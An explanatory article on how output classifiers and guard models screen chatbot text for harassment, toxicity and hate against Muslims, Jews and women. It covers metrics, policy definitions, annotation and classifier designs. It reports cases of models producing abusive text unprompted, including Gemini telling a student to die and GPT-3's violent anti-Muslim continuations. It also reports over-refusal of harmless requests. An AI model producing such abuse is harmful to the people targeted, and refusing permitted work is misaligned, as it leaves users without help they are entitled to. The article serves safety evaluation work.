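# Screening AI-written text for harassment, toxicity, and hatred of religious groups or women

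## What an output classifier does and where it sits

An output classifier is a program that checks text written by a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, against a content rule. It is separate from the model that wrote the text, and it gives the text a score, usually between 0 and 1, for each attribute in the rule, such as harassment, toxicity or hate speech. When a score reaches a set threshold, the surrounding system acts, often by withholding the answer and showing a stock apology. Companies add these classifiers because models trained to avoid abusive language still produce some of it. Classifiers also miss some offensive text and flag some acceptable text, so an evaluation should measure how often each error happens.

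Classifiers of this kind are older than today's AI chatbots. Perspective API, launched in 2017, scored readers' comments on websites for toxicity, threats and insults. Google has since decided to close it. In 2022 OpenAI opened a moderation endpoint, an online service that takes a text from a developer's program and returns scores by category. Guard models, which are language models trained to act as classifiers, followed in 2023. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) treated classifying the user's request and classifying the model's answer as two separate tasks. Since 2025 developers have also had models built to read a written policy along with the text, so they can change a rule without training a new classifier.

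### One request, from question to answer

Suppose someone asks an office chatbot for a joke about Yusuf, a Muslim colleague, for his leaving party. The chatbot might decline, write a mild joke about how much Yusuf loves spreadsheets, or write a demeaning one in which the guests search his bag for a bomb.

Many systems score the request before doing anything else. An input check may wrongly flag this request, even though it names a religion and a person without insulting either. Google acknowledges that Perspective, at launch, gave higher toxicity scores to comments that mentioned certain identity groups. If the check flags the request, the user gets a rejection instead of an answer. Some developers run the input check and the model at the same time to save about a second. OpenAI shows this arrangement in a tutorial and warns that the developer may then pay for an answer the user never sees.

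If the request passes, the model itself may still decline it, a tendency that comes mostly from training. *Safety and Fairness for Content Moderation in Generative Models* (Hao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) calls this an in-model control and distinguishes it from input and output filters, which a company can change without retraining the model. Yusuf's religion probably affects the odds of a refusal. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, among religious groups, every model tested refused most often when the group was Jews or Muslims, while Christians were repeatedly among the three groups with the fewest refusals. With jokes, the speaker's identity matters too. *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026) found that models were far more permissive when speakers joked about their own group, so the same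 office chatbot might write the joke if the user mentioned being Muslim.

The output classifier then scores the model's response. The mild joke should score low and the demeaning one high. A refusal should also score low, but OpenAI warns that a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful content. For example, a reply explaining that the chatbot will not write jokes linking Muslims with bombs uses many of the same words as such a joke.

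Whether the demeaning joke reaches the user depends on the service and how it is configured. Microsoft's Azure cloud service grades text for hate as safe, low, medium or high, and puts mockery of identity groups at medium. By default, Azure blocks hate graded medium or high in both requests and answers, so it should stop the joke. Under Google's *Safety settings* for developers who build on Gemini, the adjustable filters for harassment and hate speech are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models, because Google considers the models safe enough without them. If one of these models wrote the joke, it would reach the user unless the developer had turned a filter on.

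The last step is to act on the classifier's result. OpenAI advises developers to treat scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic blocks, so a flag might lead to human review or a block. Systems that show an answer word by word as the model writes it need a different arrangement, because part of the text may be on the screen before the check is complete. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, when the filter is down or too slow, the answer goes out unfiltered, with an error message in the accompanying data. Developers can easily overlook this failure, and a program that ignores the message will treat the unchecked answer as if it had passed the filter.

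A chatbot that can use tools, such as web search or email, has more places where abusive text can enter or leave. For these systems, Microsoft offers checks on the user's request, what the model sends to a tool, what the tool returns, and the final answer.

### Why the answer needs its own check

The request predicts the answer poorly, so screening only the request is unreliable. It would take less computation, though, because the system could avoid generating bad answers at all.

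Language models sometimes produce abusive text in response to harmless requests. *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models* (Abid, Farooqi and Zou, 2021) reports a test in which GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, continued the words "Two Muslims walked into a" 100 times. Violent language was found in 66 of the continuations. The measure was a crude list of keywords that included "shot", which could also refer to a drink, but the same measure gave only 13 to 15% for Christians. Training reduced the problem but did not reliably remove it. *Muslim-Violence Bias Persists in Debiased GPT Models* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2023) found few violent continuations in InstructGPT, a successor trained to avoid toxic text, but the rate rose several-fold when common Muslim names replaced the word "Muslim". ChatGPT showed a much stronger bias than InstructGPT with either wording.

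Newer models behave better than these older ones, but they have still occasionally given bad answers to innocent questions. In November 2024, a graduate student in Michigan was using Gemini for homework help on the difficulties of ageing adults when it told him he was "a burden on society" and asked him to die, according to CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message*. Google said the reply violated its policies, according to *Google Gemini sends threatening message to student*. There would have been no reason for an input check to stop such a conversation.

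The opposite case, a hostile request and a harmless answer, is much more common in tests. In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, a Microsoft study by Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026), trained annotators wrote 1,250 requests at varying levels of severity. The researchers sent each request to GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 with the content filters off, and annotators labelled the request and the answer independently. Of the 329 hateful requests, 305 got answers with no hate in them. A perfect filter on requests alone would have rejected all 329, and most of those rejections would have blocked harmless answers, such as a polite refusal or a correction.

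In the same study, 13 of the 37 answers labelled hateful came from requests that were not labelled hateful. Hu and colleagues observe that the answers labelled hateful tended to be refutations or counterspeech, meaning speech that answers or condemns hate, often by quoting it. The figure is therefore weak evidence that current models insult people unprompted, but better evidence that a request and its answer can get different labels. Across all the kinds of harm in the study, reviewing an answer only when its request looked harmful would have caught 77% of the harmful answers, and about 87% of the answers sent for review would have been harmless. The annotators wrote the requests to cover every level of severity, so these shares do not estimate rates in ordinary use.

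A larger test had a similar result. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, gave about 6,000 requests to seven freely downloadable models and used another model to judge the answers. At least 93% of the answers to requests labelled malicious were safe. This is partly because, in some of the data, the label marked attempts to override a chatbot's instructions, not requests for anything harmful. Hate speech was also only a small part of what the test could have detected. The differences between models are more useful to someone building a screen: 509 requests drew a harmful answer from at least one model, but only 18 drew one from all seven. An input classifier with no information about the model behind it therefore cannot predict which requests that model will handle badly.

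The user's request still matters when judging the model's answer. If a user asks whether Yusuf is a terrorist and the model replies "obviously", the reply calls him a terrorist without using an offensive word. Some guard models therefore read the request and the answer together to judge the answer.

### Counting the mistakes

Suppose the office chatbot has produced 1,000 answers to requests like the one about Yusuf. People read them all and judge 100 to be demeaning and 900 acceptable, the acceptable ones being a mixture of mild jokes and refusals. The classifier scores the same answers, with these invented results:

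| | Demeaning | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Passed | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The 45 acceptable answers that the classifier flagged are false positives. The 20 demeaning answers that it passed are false negatives. Most published results are ratios of numbers in a table like this one:

- Precision is the share of flagged answers that really violate the rule: 80 of 125, or 64%.
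- Recall is the share of violating answers that the classifier flags: 80 of 100, or 80%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable answers that the classifier flags: 45 of 900, or 5%.
- F1 combines precision and recall in one number, twice their product divided by their sum. Here it is 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / (0.64 + 0.80), or about 0.71. A perfect classifier scores 1.

The false-positive rate, which is 5% in the table, is easily confused with the share of flags that are wrong, which is 36%. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 5% rate while a reviewer who reads the blocked answers correctly complains that more than a third of them were blocked by mistake.

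Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct. It is 93.5% here, but a classifier that never flagged anything would reach 90%. Hu and colleagues saw this problem when they had the language model DeepSeek V3.1 grade the answers in their study against Microsoft's published definitions. It got 96% of the labels right because most answers were safe, but its recall on harmful content was 32% and its precision was 39%.

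F1 avoids that problem, but it gives precision and recall equal weight, and a company may care more about one than the other. OpenAI describes the trade-off as one between annoying customers with false positives and doing lasting harm to the business with false negatives. The right balance would presumably differ between a tool for comic novelists and a homework helper for children.

Mishra and colleagues trained five classifiers on requests paired with answers, then tested them with and without the answers. Four of the five had precision of 46 to 49% on the request alone and 58 to 64% with the answer included. The fifth, a version of Llama Guard, rose from 7% to 75% precision, and with the answer included it had recall of 88% and an F1 of 0.81. The comparison is somewhat unfair to request-only screening because the researchers trained none of the classifiers on requests alone.

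All of these figures also depend on the judgement of whoever labelled the answers. When two people labelled the same 1,050 pairs for Mishra and colleagues, one marked 161 as harmful and the other 103. A classifier that agreed perfectly with the first person would have at least 58 false positives when scored against the second person's labels.

### Over-blocking and over-refusal

When a user asks for a mild, acceptable joke about Yusuf and gets an apology, either the model wrote the joke and the classifier withheld it, which is over-blocking, or the model declined to write it, which is over-refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) illustrates over-refusal with a programmer who asks how to kill a Python process, meaning how to stop a running program. A cautious model may reject the request because of the word "kill".

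Research papers do not always use separate terms for a model's refusal and a classifier's block. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) uses "over-refusal" for the false positives of a guard model, which is a separate classifier. Users can't easily tell the two apart either, because the messages look alike, and in both cases they conclude that the AI would not give the answer. In OpenAI's tutorial, the program replaces a flagged answer with "Sorry, we're not permitted to give this answer", while one of GPT-4's own refusals in the study by Hu and colleagues reads "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that request."

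Developers can usually tell an answer withheld by the classifier from a refusal written by the model. When Azure's filter withholds an answer, the accompanying data gives "content_filter" as the reason the text ended, whereas a refusal arrives as an ordinary completed answer. Raising the classifier's threshold may release a withheld joke, but it won't help if the model refused to write one.

The two-by-two table also doesn't show over-refusal. A refusal is an acceptable text, so when the classifier passes it, it counts among the 855 correct decisions in the lower row. A chatbot that refused every request for a joke could have no false positives and still be useless to people who want jokes. Catching over-refusal requires counting refusals separately. *WildGuard* (2024) describes a guard model that does this, with separate labels for whether the request is harmful, whether the answer is a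 refusal, and whether the answer is harmful.

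## Writing the rule: toxicity, harassment, cyberbullying and hate speech

Developers can't count a classifier's mistakes until they decide which texts break the rule. Several organisations have published rules that developers can adopt, and the choice matters because a personal insult breaks some of these rules but not others. Every rule leaves hard cases to the people who label the examples, and they often disagree.

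### The published definitions side by side

OpenAI's moderation endpoint has separate categories for harassment and hate. Perspective API scores text on several attributes. Its *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity, and *peRspective*, a software package for using the service, reproduces the definitions of the other attributes. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) sets out the hate category of MLCommons, an industry non-profit that builds benchmarks. Meta built its guard model Llama Guard 4 around MLCommons's list of hazards. Google's *Model Page* for ShieldGemma, a family of guard models, includes policies on harassment and hate. The United Nations wrote its definition of hate speech to guide its own work, not for use in software, but it settles some points that the others leave open.

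| Scheme | Category | Content covered | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Harassment | Harassing language that the text expresses, incites or promotes | Anyone |
| OpenAI | Hate | Hate that the text expresses, incites or promotes | People of a particular religion, race, ethnicity, nationality, caste, gender, sexual orientation or disability status |
| Perspective | Toxicity | Rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comments likely to drive people out of a discussion | None needed |
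| Perspective | Insult | Insulting, inflammatory or negative comments | A person or group |
| Perspective | Identity attack | Negative or hateful comments | Someone, because of their identity |
| Perspective | Threat | An intention to inflict pain, injury or violence | A person or group |
| MLCommons | Hate | Demeaning or dehumanising content | People, because of "sensitive, personal characteristics" |
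| ShieldGemma | Harassment | "malicious, intimidating, bullying, or abusive content" | Another individual |
| ShieldGemma | Hate | Slurs, promotion of discrimination, calls to violence, and belittling or dehumanising content | People with a protected status |
| UN | Hate speech | Attacks, and "pejorative or discriminatory language" | A person or group, because of who they are |

OpenAI's scheme leaves the fewest targets uncovered. In its documentation, for example, hateful content about chess players counts as harassment because they are not a protected group. The scheme's weakness is that it defines harassment as harassing language, so a developer learns little about how unpleasant a text has to be to count.

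Both OpenAI categories have a "threatening" variant for content that also includes violence or serious harm towards the target. These variants seem to be less reliable. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives each category a score that summarises precision and recall across all thresholds, where 1 is perfect. Harassment scored 0.83 and threatening harassment 0.64, while hate scored 0.79 and threatening hate 0.71. Rare categories tend to score lower on this measure, so the gap may not mean that threats are harder to recognise. A developer who plans to treat threats more severely should test those variants separately.

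Perspective's toxicity category is the only one here that doesn't require a target. In the examples published with *peRspective* in 2021, "What the hell is going on?" scored 0.61 for toxicity, while a comment calling another commenter "just an idiot" scored 0.93. Because toxicity covers so much, it is a poor measure of hate speech. *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities* (2024) compared Perspective's toxicity and identity-attack scores on test sentences about hate. The scores differed most on harmless swearing, abuse of individuals, and reclaimed slurs (slurs that members of the insulted group use among themselves). These all scored high for toxicity and low for identity attack, and identity attack was the more accurate measure of hate for every group tested. *HateBench* (2025), a test of hate-speech detectors on model-written text, accordingly used identity attack rather than toxicity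 to assess Perspective.

*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) surveys 241 papers that use or study the Perspective API, which closes at the end of 2026. It describes a recurring pattern in which researchers study hate speech or the safety of language models by measuring toxicity, without mentioning the difference. Anyone choosing a classifier based on published results should therefore check which attribute the researchers measured.

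The MLCommons scheme has no general harassment category. Ghosh and colleagues state that an acceptable answer may demean people for their profession, political affiliation or criminal history. The scheme covers threats, intimidation and psychological abuse under non-violent crimes, and sexual harassment under sex-related crimes, but an answer violates those categories only if it enables, encourages or endorses the crime. Because it doesn't cover ordinary personal insults, a company that wants to stop its chatbot insulting people should not rely on Llama Guard's default categories.

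ShieldGemma covers insults, but its harassment policy concerns content aimed at "another individual". Neither of its two policies seems to cover abuse of an unprotected group, such as estate agents. Its examples of harassment also include denying tragic events, which no other scheme here lists as harassment.

The lists of protected characteristics differ too. ShieldGemma's list includes age and veteran status, which OpenAI and Meta leave out. Meta's list, in *Llama Guard 4 12B*, includes serious disease, which the other two omit. The UN's list is open-ended and also covers language and economic or social origin.

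According to the United Nations' *Understanding hate speech*, the term does not cover communication about states, public officials, religious leaders or tenets of faith. None of the companies' definitions makes this exclusion explicit. The UN also notes that its definition is not a legal one and is broader than the incitement that international human rights law prohibits. A developer who adopts the UN definition will block a good deal of lawful speech.

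### Eight texts under five rules

The table below shows how the written definitions differ by applying them to eight invented or adapted texts. The entries are readings of the rules, not scores from the classifiers, which may behave differently.

| Text | Perspective | OpenAI | ShieldGemma | MLCommons hate | UN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dan, your report is rubbish and so are you." | Toxicity, insult | Harassment | Harassment | Acceptable | Not hate speech |
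| "Chess players are pathetic." | Toxicity, insult | Harassment | Probably acceptable | Acceptable | Not hate speech |
| "What the hell is going on?" | Possibly toxicity | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable | Not hate speech |
| "Post that photo, Priya, and you'll regret it." | Toxicity, possibly threat | Harassment, possibly threatening | Harassment | Acceptable | Not hate speech |
| "Women are so caring that they're happier without the burden of management." | Arguably identity attack | Arguably hate | Hate | Hate | Hate speech |
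| News summary: "The councillor said Muslims 'don't belong here', and residents walked out." | Unclear | Probably acceptable | Unclear | Acceptable | The remark is hate speech, the report of it is not |
| Fiction: "'I don't serve your kind,' the villain told the Jewish tailor." | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Acceptable | Unclear |
| "Islam's inheritance rules are unfair to daughters." | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable | Not hate speech |

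The message to Priya passes only the hate rule. Under MLCommons's full scheme, an annotator could still mark it as intimidation.

The sentence about women contains no rude words and even sounds like a compliment. A rule about demeaning people fits it well, but a rule about hatred does not. To filter its questions and answers, *StreamingQA* (2022) adapted Perspective's identity attack category by adding discriminatory and stereotyping content, including doubtful claims that a text only implies. Meta goes further in the longer description of Llama Guard's hate category in its *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, which adds that models should not create content that "perpetuates negative stereotypes". That wording does not mention protected groups, so read literally it could cover a joke about dull accountants. There are separate disputes about whether the example is misogyny or milder sexism, and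 about when criticism of a religion becomes hostility to its followers.

A rule needs written exceptions for cases like the news summary and the villain, and Ghosh and colleagues provide them for both. Characters in a story may say things that a chatbot may not say in conversation, and hateful views may appear in educational or documentary material if the victims are treated respectfully. The other schemes' published definitions have no such exceptions. OpenAI's wording arguably does not need one for the news summary, since reporting a remark does not express or promote it, but a classifier still has to recognize this from a sentence containing the remark.

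OpenAI suggests that a creative-writing platform might set a higher threshold for some sensitive topics. This is easy to do, but it releases every text that scores below the new threshold, including abuse outside fiction. A written exception for fiction is more precise, but it needs a limit, because a user could otherwise ask for a "story" that consists entirely of insults to a real colleague. A sensible limit would be to exclude text that targets a real private person.

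A classifier may not follow a better rule. Google warns that ShieldGemma is highly sensitive to how the developer describes the policy. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested four moderation systems and four general-purpose models on 300 social media posts containing slurs, some reclaimed and some derogatory. They also added explicit definitions of the two uses to the prompt. Only systems that take their policy from the prompt could respond to these definitions, which changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. People wrote the posts, which cover only three slurs, so the result may not carry over to cases such as an exception for fiction in model-written text. Still, it is a good reason to test a revised rule on labelled examples before trusting it.

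### Cyberbullying as a course of conduct

Definitions of cyberbullying usually include repeated abuse and an imbalance of power. The target may be younger, outnumbered or less popular than the people sending the messages. A single message rarely shows either the repetition or the imbalance, and a classifier is usually given only one text. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Perspective scored a text without information about who sent it, who received it or what came before.

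None of the five schemes has a category for cyberbullying. ShieldGemma's harassment policy mentions bullying, but as a quality of a single text. The MLCommons benchmark tests one request and one answer at a time, and MLCommons says the benchmark excludes hazards that need a longer context or repeated interactions. A good grade on it is therefore no evidence that a model will refuse to help with a campaign against a classmate.

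Suppose a pupil asks a chatbot to write a message telling Priya that nobody saved her a seat at lunch. The message is unkind, but most harassment rules would allow it. A reasonable person would judge it differently if it were the tenth such message about Priya that evening, and a screen can take some account of that repetition.

When the requests are all in one conversation, the guard model can read the earlier ones. Meta's template for Llama Guard includes the conversation so far and instructs the model to judge only the last message. Developers can also rewrite the categories, so a school could add one for repeated unkind messages to the same named person. ShieldGemma's published template has room for only one request and one answer.

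When the requests are spread over several conversations, the service has to keep a record for each account. OpenAI lists intervening with accounts that submit flagged content among the uses of its moderation results. Counting flags can make a weak classifier more useful. Imagine one that flags 40% of subtly cruel messages and 5% of harmless ones, and suppose its errors are independent. These are the chances of reaching a given number of flags in a series of ten messages:

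| Flags needed before the service acts | Cruel series caught | Harmless series caught by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 40% |
| 3 | 83% | 1% |

A classifier that misses one message about the lunch table will probably miss the next one too, so real errors are not independent and the real gain would be smaller. Waiting for several flags should still protect most harmless users. Keeping the record reduces users' privacy, which is a particular concern when they are children.

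Some warning signs appear in a single request. A user may name a classmate, ask for twenty versions of an insult, want a message that seems to come from someone else, or mention that the target is new and has no friends. But a classifier cannot detect whether anyone sent the messages, or whether the user is the bully or a bullied child drafting a reply. It therefore makes sense to label individual texts as harassment and leave any finding of cyberbullying to a person who can look at the whole series of messages.

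### From a rule to labels

Developers need labeled examples to train a classifier and to measure its errors. People usually supply at least some of these labels by reading texts and applying a written guideline.

A guideline is longer than a definition because it also has to cover cases the definition doesn't settle. Ghosh and colleagues tell annotators to set aside their personal views and apply the policy. Annotators judge only the answer, but they may use the request as context. If a text is truly ambiguous, they lean towards marking it as benign, and if they cannot decide, they send it for further review. Because annotators favor benign readings, a classifier trained on their labels will learn to pass borderline insults.

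Good guidelines also describe what does not count. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) prints labelling instructions for a language model that were produced by GEPA, a program that improves prompts automatically. The instructions count hostility as an identity attack only if it targets a protected identity. Mentioning an identity, discussing discrimination, and criticising beliefs or institutions do not qualify. Ridicule or a command to leave can count as an insult, but factual criticism without belittling language does not automatically count. Human annotators need the same kind of guidance. Without it, some will flag the sentence about inheritance rules just because it is negative and mentions Islam.

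The guideline must also match the company's published rule. Hartmann and colleagues found that the guideline for Perspective let annotators label a comment toxic for rudeness alone, even though Perspective's public definition also requires that the comment be likely to make people leave a discussion.

Companies often give each text to three or five annotators and measure how well they agree. The simplest measure is the share of texts to which two annotators give the same label, but this is misleading when violations are rare. Suppose two annotators each flag 10 texts out of 100, but only 5 texts are flagged by both. They agree on 90 texts, the 85 they both passed and the 5 they both flagged. But they agree on only 5 of the 15 texts that at least one of them flagged.

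Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for two annotators, corrects for this by subtracting the agreement they would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If both people flagged 10% of answers at random, they would both flag 1% and both pass 81%, so chance agreement is 82%. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. For larger groups of annotators, researchers use related statistics such as Krippendorff's alpha.

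In the study by Mishra and colleagues, one annotator marked far more pairs as harmful than the other. By the same formula, kappa could not have been higher than about 0.75, even if the first annotator had marked every pair that the second did.

When agreement is low, somebody has to read the disputed texts to find out why. If annotators split over every piece of fiction, the guideline probably lacks an exception for it, and the company should write one and have the texts labelled again. If one annotator consistently disagrees with the others, that person may be careless or may have misunderstood the task. The remaining disputes are harder to resolve, because the annotators understand the rule and still differ over whether a sentence is demeaning.

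### Who the annotators are

The remaining disagreements between annotators are related to their beliefs. The best-known evidence comes from *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), in which Sap and colleagues ran two online studies with politically and demographically varied participants, who answered questions about their beliefs and rated posts containing anti-Black language, African American English or vulgar words. Participants who were more conservative, or who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to rate the anti-Black posts as toxic and more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic. These are associations, so they do not show that changing someone's beliefs would change their labels. Still, a company that recruits different annotators may well get a different classifier from the same guideline.

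*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* found that people who had experienced harassment were more likely to rate a comment as toxic. Tuning a classifier to individual people's judgements improved accuracy by an average of 86% over a single classifier for everyone. This is a relative improvement, and part of it may reflect how badly the single classifier matched individual opinions. Perspective API's research page also lists a study in which annotators' identity had a statistically significant effect on their toxicity labels for comments about identity.

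Chance and Chang used a dataset of 300 posts that deals directly with identity. At least five members of the relevant community labelled each post, and the dataset keeps every label rather than choosing one as correct. Annotators had to assume that the author belonged to the group, so they did not have to guess. None of the systems reliably agreed with the community's judgement, and all did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities.

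A chatbot does not belong to any of the communities that reclaim slurs, so a reclaimed slur is harder to defend when the chatbot uses it in its own voice. If it is drafting a post for a member of the group, though, the slur may still count as that member's own words. An annotation guideline for model-written text should therefore specify whose words the chatbot is writing.

### One label or the whole spread

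Most developers reduce the annotators' votes to a single label by majority. This is practical because the screen must either show an answer or withhold it. A single label is also easy to train on and lets a company calculate precision and recall in the usual way. Most importantly, once a company has decided what its rule means, an annotator's job is to apply it. If the rule allows swearing, an annotator who finds swearing offensive should not get a partial vote against it.

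A vote of three to two produces the same label as a vote of five to zero, so a classifier trained on these labels learns to treat a contested joke and an obvious insult as equally bad. When a company then tests the classifier on a text that split the voters three to two, it will count the minority's answer as simply wrong.

A majority of annotators can also outvote the people a text is about. Suppose a company draws five annotators at random for each text, and one in five people in its pool belongs to the group that the text insults. About a third of the texts will have no annotator from that group, and only about 6% will have a majority from it. If members of the group recognise a stereotype that the others miss, the text will nearly always be labelled acceptable. Recruiting more annotators from the group would help, although members of a group also disagree with one another.

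Keeping the spread of annotators' votes means storing every vote and using the proportions. A text that three of five people flagged can enter training with a target of 0.6 instead of 1, and a company can report its classifier's errors separately for unanimous and divided texts. However, the proportions do not distinguish principled disagreement from mistakes made by tired annotators, and they are rough with only five votes. Someone must still decide what to do with a text at 0.6.

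The case for storing the individual votes seems much stronger than the case against. Storage is cheap, and a company can always calculate a majority label from the votes but cannot recover the votes from the label. For threats and open insults, where a clear guideline should produce high agreement, the majority label is probably good enough. For polite stereotypes and reclaimed slurs, a divided vote is useful because it lets the company see which of its classifier's "mistakes" a reasonable person would also have made.

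## How a classifier turns a text into scores

A company with a rule and some labelled examples can choose among three main types of classifier. The first reads the text once and gives a separate score for each attribute. The second asks a language model whether the text violates a policy and calculates a score from the probability of "yes" relative to "no". The third and most recent is a language model that reads the developer's own policy and writes out its reasoning before giving a label. The newer designs make a rule easier to change, but they usually take longer to check each text.

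### One output per attribute

Many classifiers of this kind use an encoder, a neural network that takes in a whole text at once and represents it as numbers. Take the sentence "Women like you are too stupid to run a meeting, Priya." The classifier processes it in four steps:

1. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each one with a number from a fixed list.
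2. The encoder turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and adjusts it according to the tokens around it. The vector for "stupid" then reflects the fact that the word describes women.
3. The encoder combines these vectors into one vector for the whole text.
4. For each attribute, a small output layer multiplies this vector by weights learned in training and adds up the results. The total, called a logit, can be any positive or negative number. A sigmoid function turns it into a score between 0 and 1.

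The sigmoid function is:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−logit))

Here exp(x) means the constant e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. With invented logits, the sentence about Priya might get these scores:

| Attribute | Logit | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Insult | 2.2 | 0.90 |
| Hate | 0.8 | 0.69 |
| Threat | −3.0 | 0.05 |

Each attribute has its own sigmoid, so one text can score high on both insult and hate. A softmax, the usual function for picking one label out of several, would force the three scores to add up to 1. Hate would then score only 0.20, because the sentence is an even clearer insult. A hate score of 0.69 means a 69% chance that the text is hateful only if the classifier is well calibrated.

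OpenAI's first moderation model worked in much the same way, but used a small GPT model, which processes text from left to right, instead of an encoder. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes replacing the layer that predicts the next word with eight small networks, one for each category. The paper reports that a single network with eight outputs needed more parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and let the categories interfere with one another.

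A newer example, *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026), puts the label names into the encoder's input alongside the text. A developer can choose which supported checks to run, such as harm categories or refusal detection, and get all the results from one pass.

### A yes-or-no question

A guard model can instead receive a policy, a text and the question of whether the text violates the policy. Language models write by giving a logit to every token that could come next. Google's ShieldGemma uses only the logits for "Yes" and "No":

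score = exp(yes) / (exp(yes) + exp(no))

Suppose the logit for "Yes" is 3.1 and the logit for "No" is 1.4. Then exp(3.1) is about 22.20 and exp(1.4) is about 4.06, so the score is 22.20 / (22.20 + 4.06), or about 0.85. The score depends only on the gap between the two logits, so applying the sigmoid function to the gap of 1.7 gives the same result. The arithmetic is therefore the same as for a single attribute, but the logits now depend on how the developer words the policy.

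Each question produces one score, so a developer who wants separate scores for harassment and hate has to ask two questions and run the classifier twice. A text can score high on both. Asking about both policies in one question would take only one run, but the developer could no longer tell which of them the text violated.

Other guard models write a short verdict. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard writes a severity level and a category, and for answers it also writes whether they are refusals. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the category "Unethical Acts" includes hate speech, harassment, insults, stereotypes and defamation. A company that wants to block hate but allow ordinary insults can't do so with these labels alone.

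### A model that reads the policy and reasons

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of guard models that anyone can download. The developer supplies a policy and a text, and the model writes out its reasoning and then a label. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that a traditional classifier is never given the policy and has to infer it from texts that people labelled according to it.

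OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends a policy with four parts: instructions, definitions, criteria for what does and does not violate the rule, and short borderline examples. A policy for the office chatbot might define "demeaning", allow jokes about a colleague's love of spreadsheets, prohibit jokes that link a colleague's religion with violence, and give two or three examples of each. The guide suggests 400 to 600 tokens, roughly 300 to 450 English words, although the model can handle policies of about 10,000 tokens. It also recommends avoiding words like "generally" and "usually" in the policy and sending ambiguous cases to a person.

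The developer chooses whether the answer is a bare 0 or 1, or a label with the rule number and a brief reason. The guide's sample output gives confidence as the word "high" rather than as a graded score, which makes it harder to adjust the screen's strictness by moving a threshold.

OpenAI says that putting several policies in one prompt lowers accuracy slightly. Its own test used several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the model got every policy right. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports scores of 46.3% for the larger model and 43.6% for the smaller one, compared with about 32% for the general-purpose models from which OpenAI made them. A model's score on this test can be much lower than its accuracy on each individual policy. If there were five policies and errors were independent, a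 model that was right about each policy 86% of the time would get all five right only 47% of the time.

The written reasoning can help a developer find an unclear policy. If it repeatedly describes a joke about spreadsheets as demeaning to Yusuf, the definition of "demeaning" probably needs work. But OpenAI warns that the reasoning can include invented content that does not reflect the policy. *ConsisGuard* (2026) treats a rationale as grounded only if it identifies the relevant risk, cites or paraphrases the matching rule, and connects that rule to the text.

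Other work in 2026 has tried to make reasoning faster. *RealGuard* (2026) describes guard models that replace most of the written reasoning with internal numerical steps. They take 27 to 57 milliseconds per decision, depending on size, which is 12.6 to 15.7 times faster than GuardReasoner, an earlier guard that writes out its reasoning. Developers also have less policy writing to do, at least for younger users, because OpenAI announced ready-made policies for gpt-oss-safeguard in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (March 2026).

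### Cost, speed and changing the rule

| | One output per attribute | Yes-or-no question | Policy and written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | GLiGuard | ShieldGemma | gpt-oss-safeguard |
| Computation | One pass for all attributes | One pass per policy | One pass for every token the model writes |
| Time per text | 26 to 73 ms | 85 to 314 ms | Roughly 300 to 900 ms for GuardReasoner |
| Same text, same settings | Same score | Same score | Reasoning and label may vary |
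| When the rule changes | Relabel examples and retrain | Edit the policy and retest | Edit the policy and retest |

Zaratiana and colleagues timed GLiGuard and ShieldGemma on the same chip, with texts of 64 to 1,024 tokens. They used the 27-billion-parameter version of ShieldGemma, which has about 90 times as many parameters as GLiGuard, so much of the gap comes from size rather than design. The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard took longer than either, 423 to 486 milliseconds, because it writes a verdict of several tokens. The range for GuardReasoner comes from the speed-up in *RealGuard*, a separate test, so it is only a rough comparison.

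Suppose a company decides to allow insults aimed at politicians. If its classifier gives one score per attribute, annotators have to relabel the affected examples and the company has to retrain the classifier. Raising the threshold for insults would be quicker, but it would also let through insults aimed at other people. If the company uses a model that takes the written policy as input, it can add a sentence to the policy and test the change the same afternoon.

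When a guard model reads a policy, the order of the rules can affect its accuracy. *LPG* (2026) reports that reordering the rules alone changed accuracy by up to 7.4 percentage points in models that don't reason. Developers should therefore retest a model after any change to its policy, even a change of layout.

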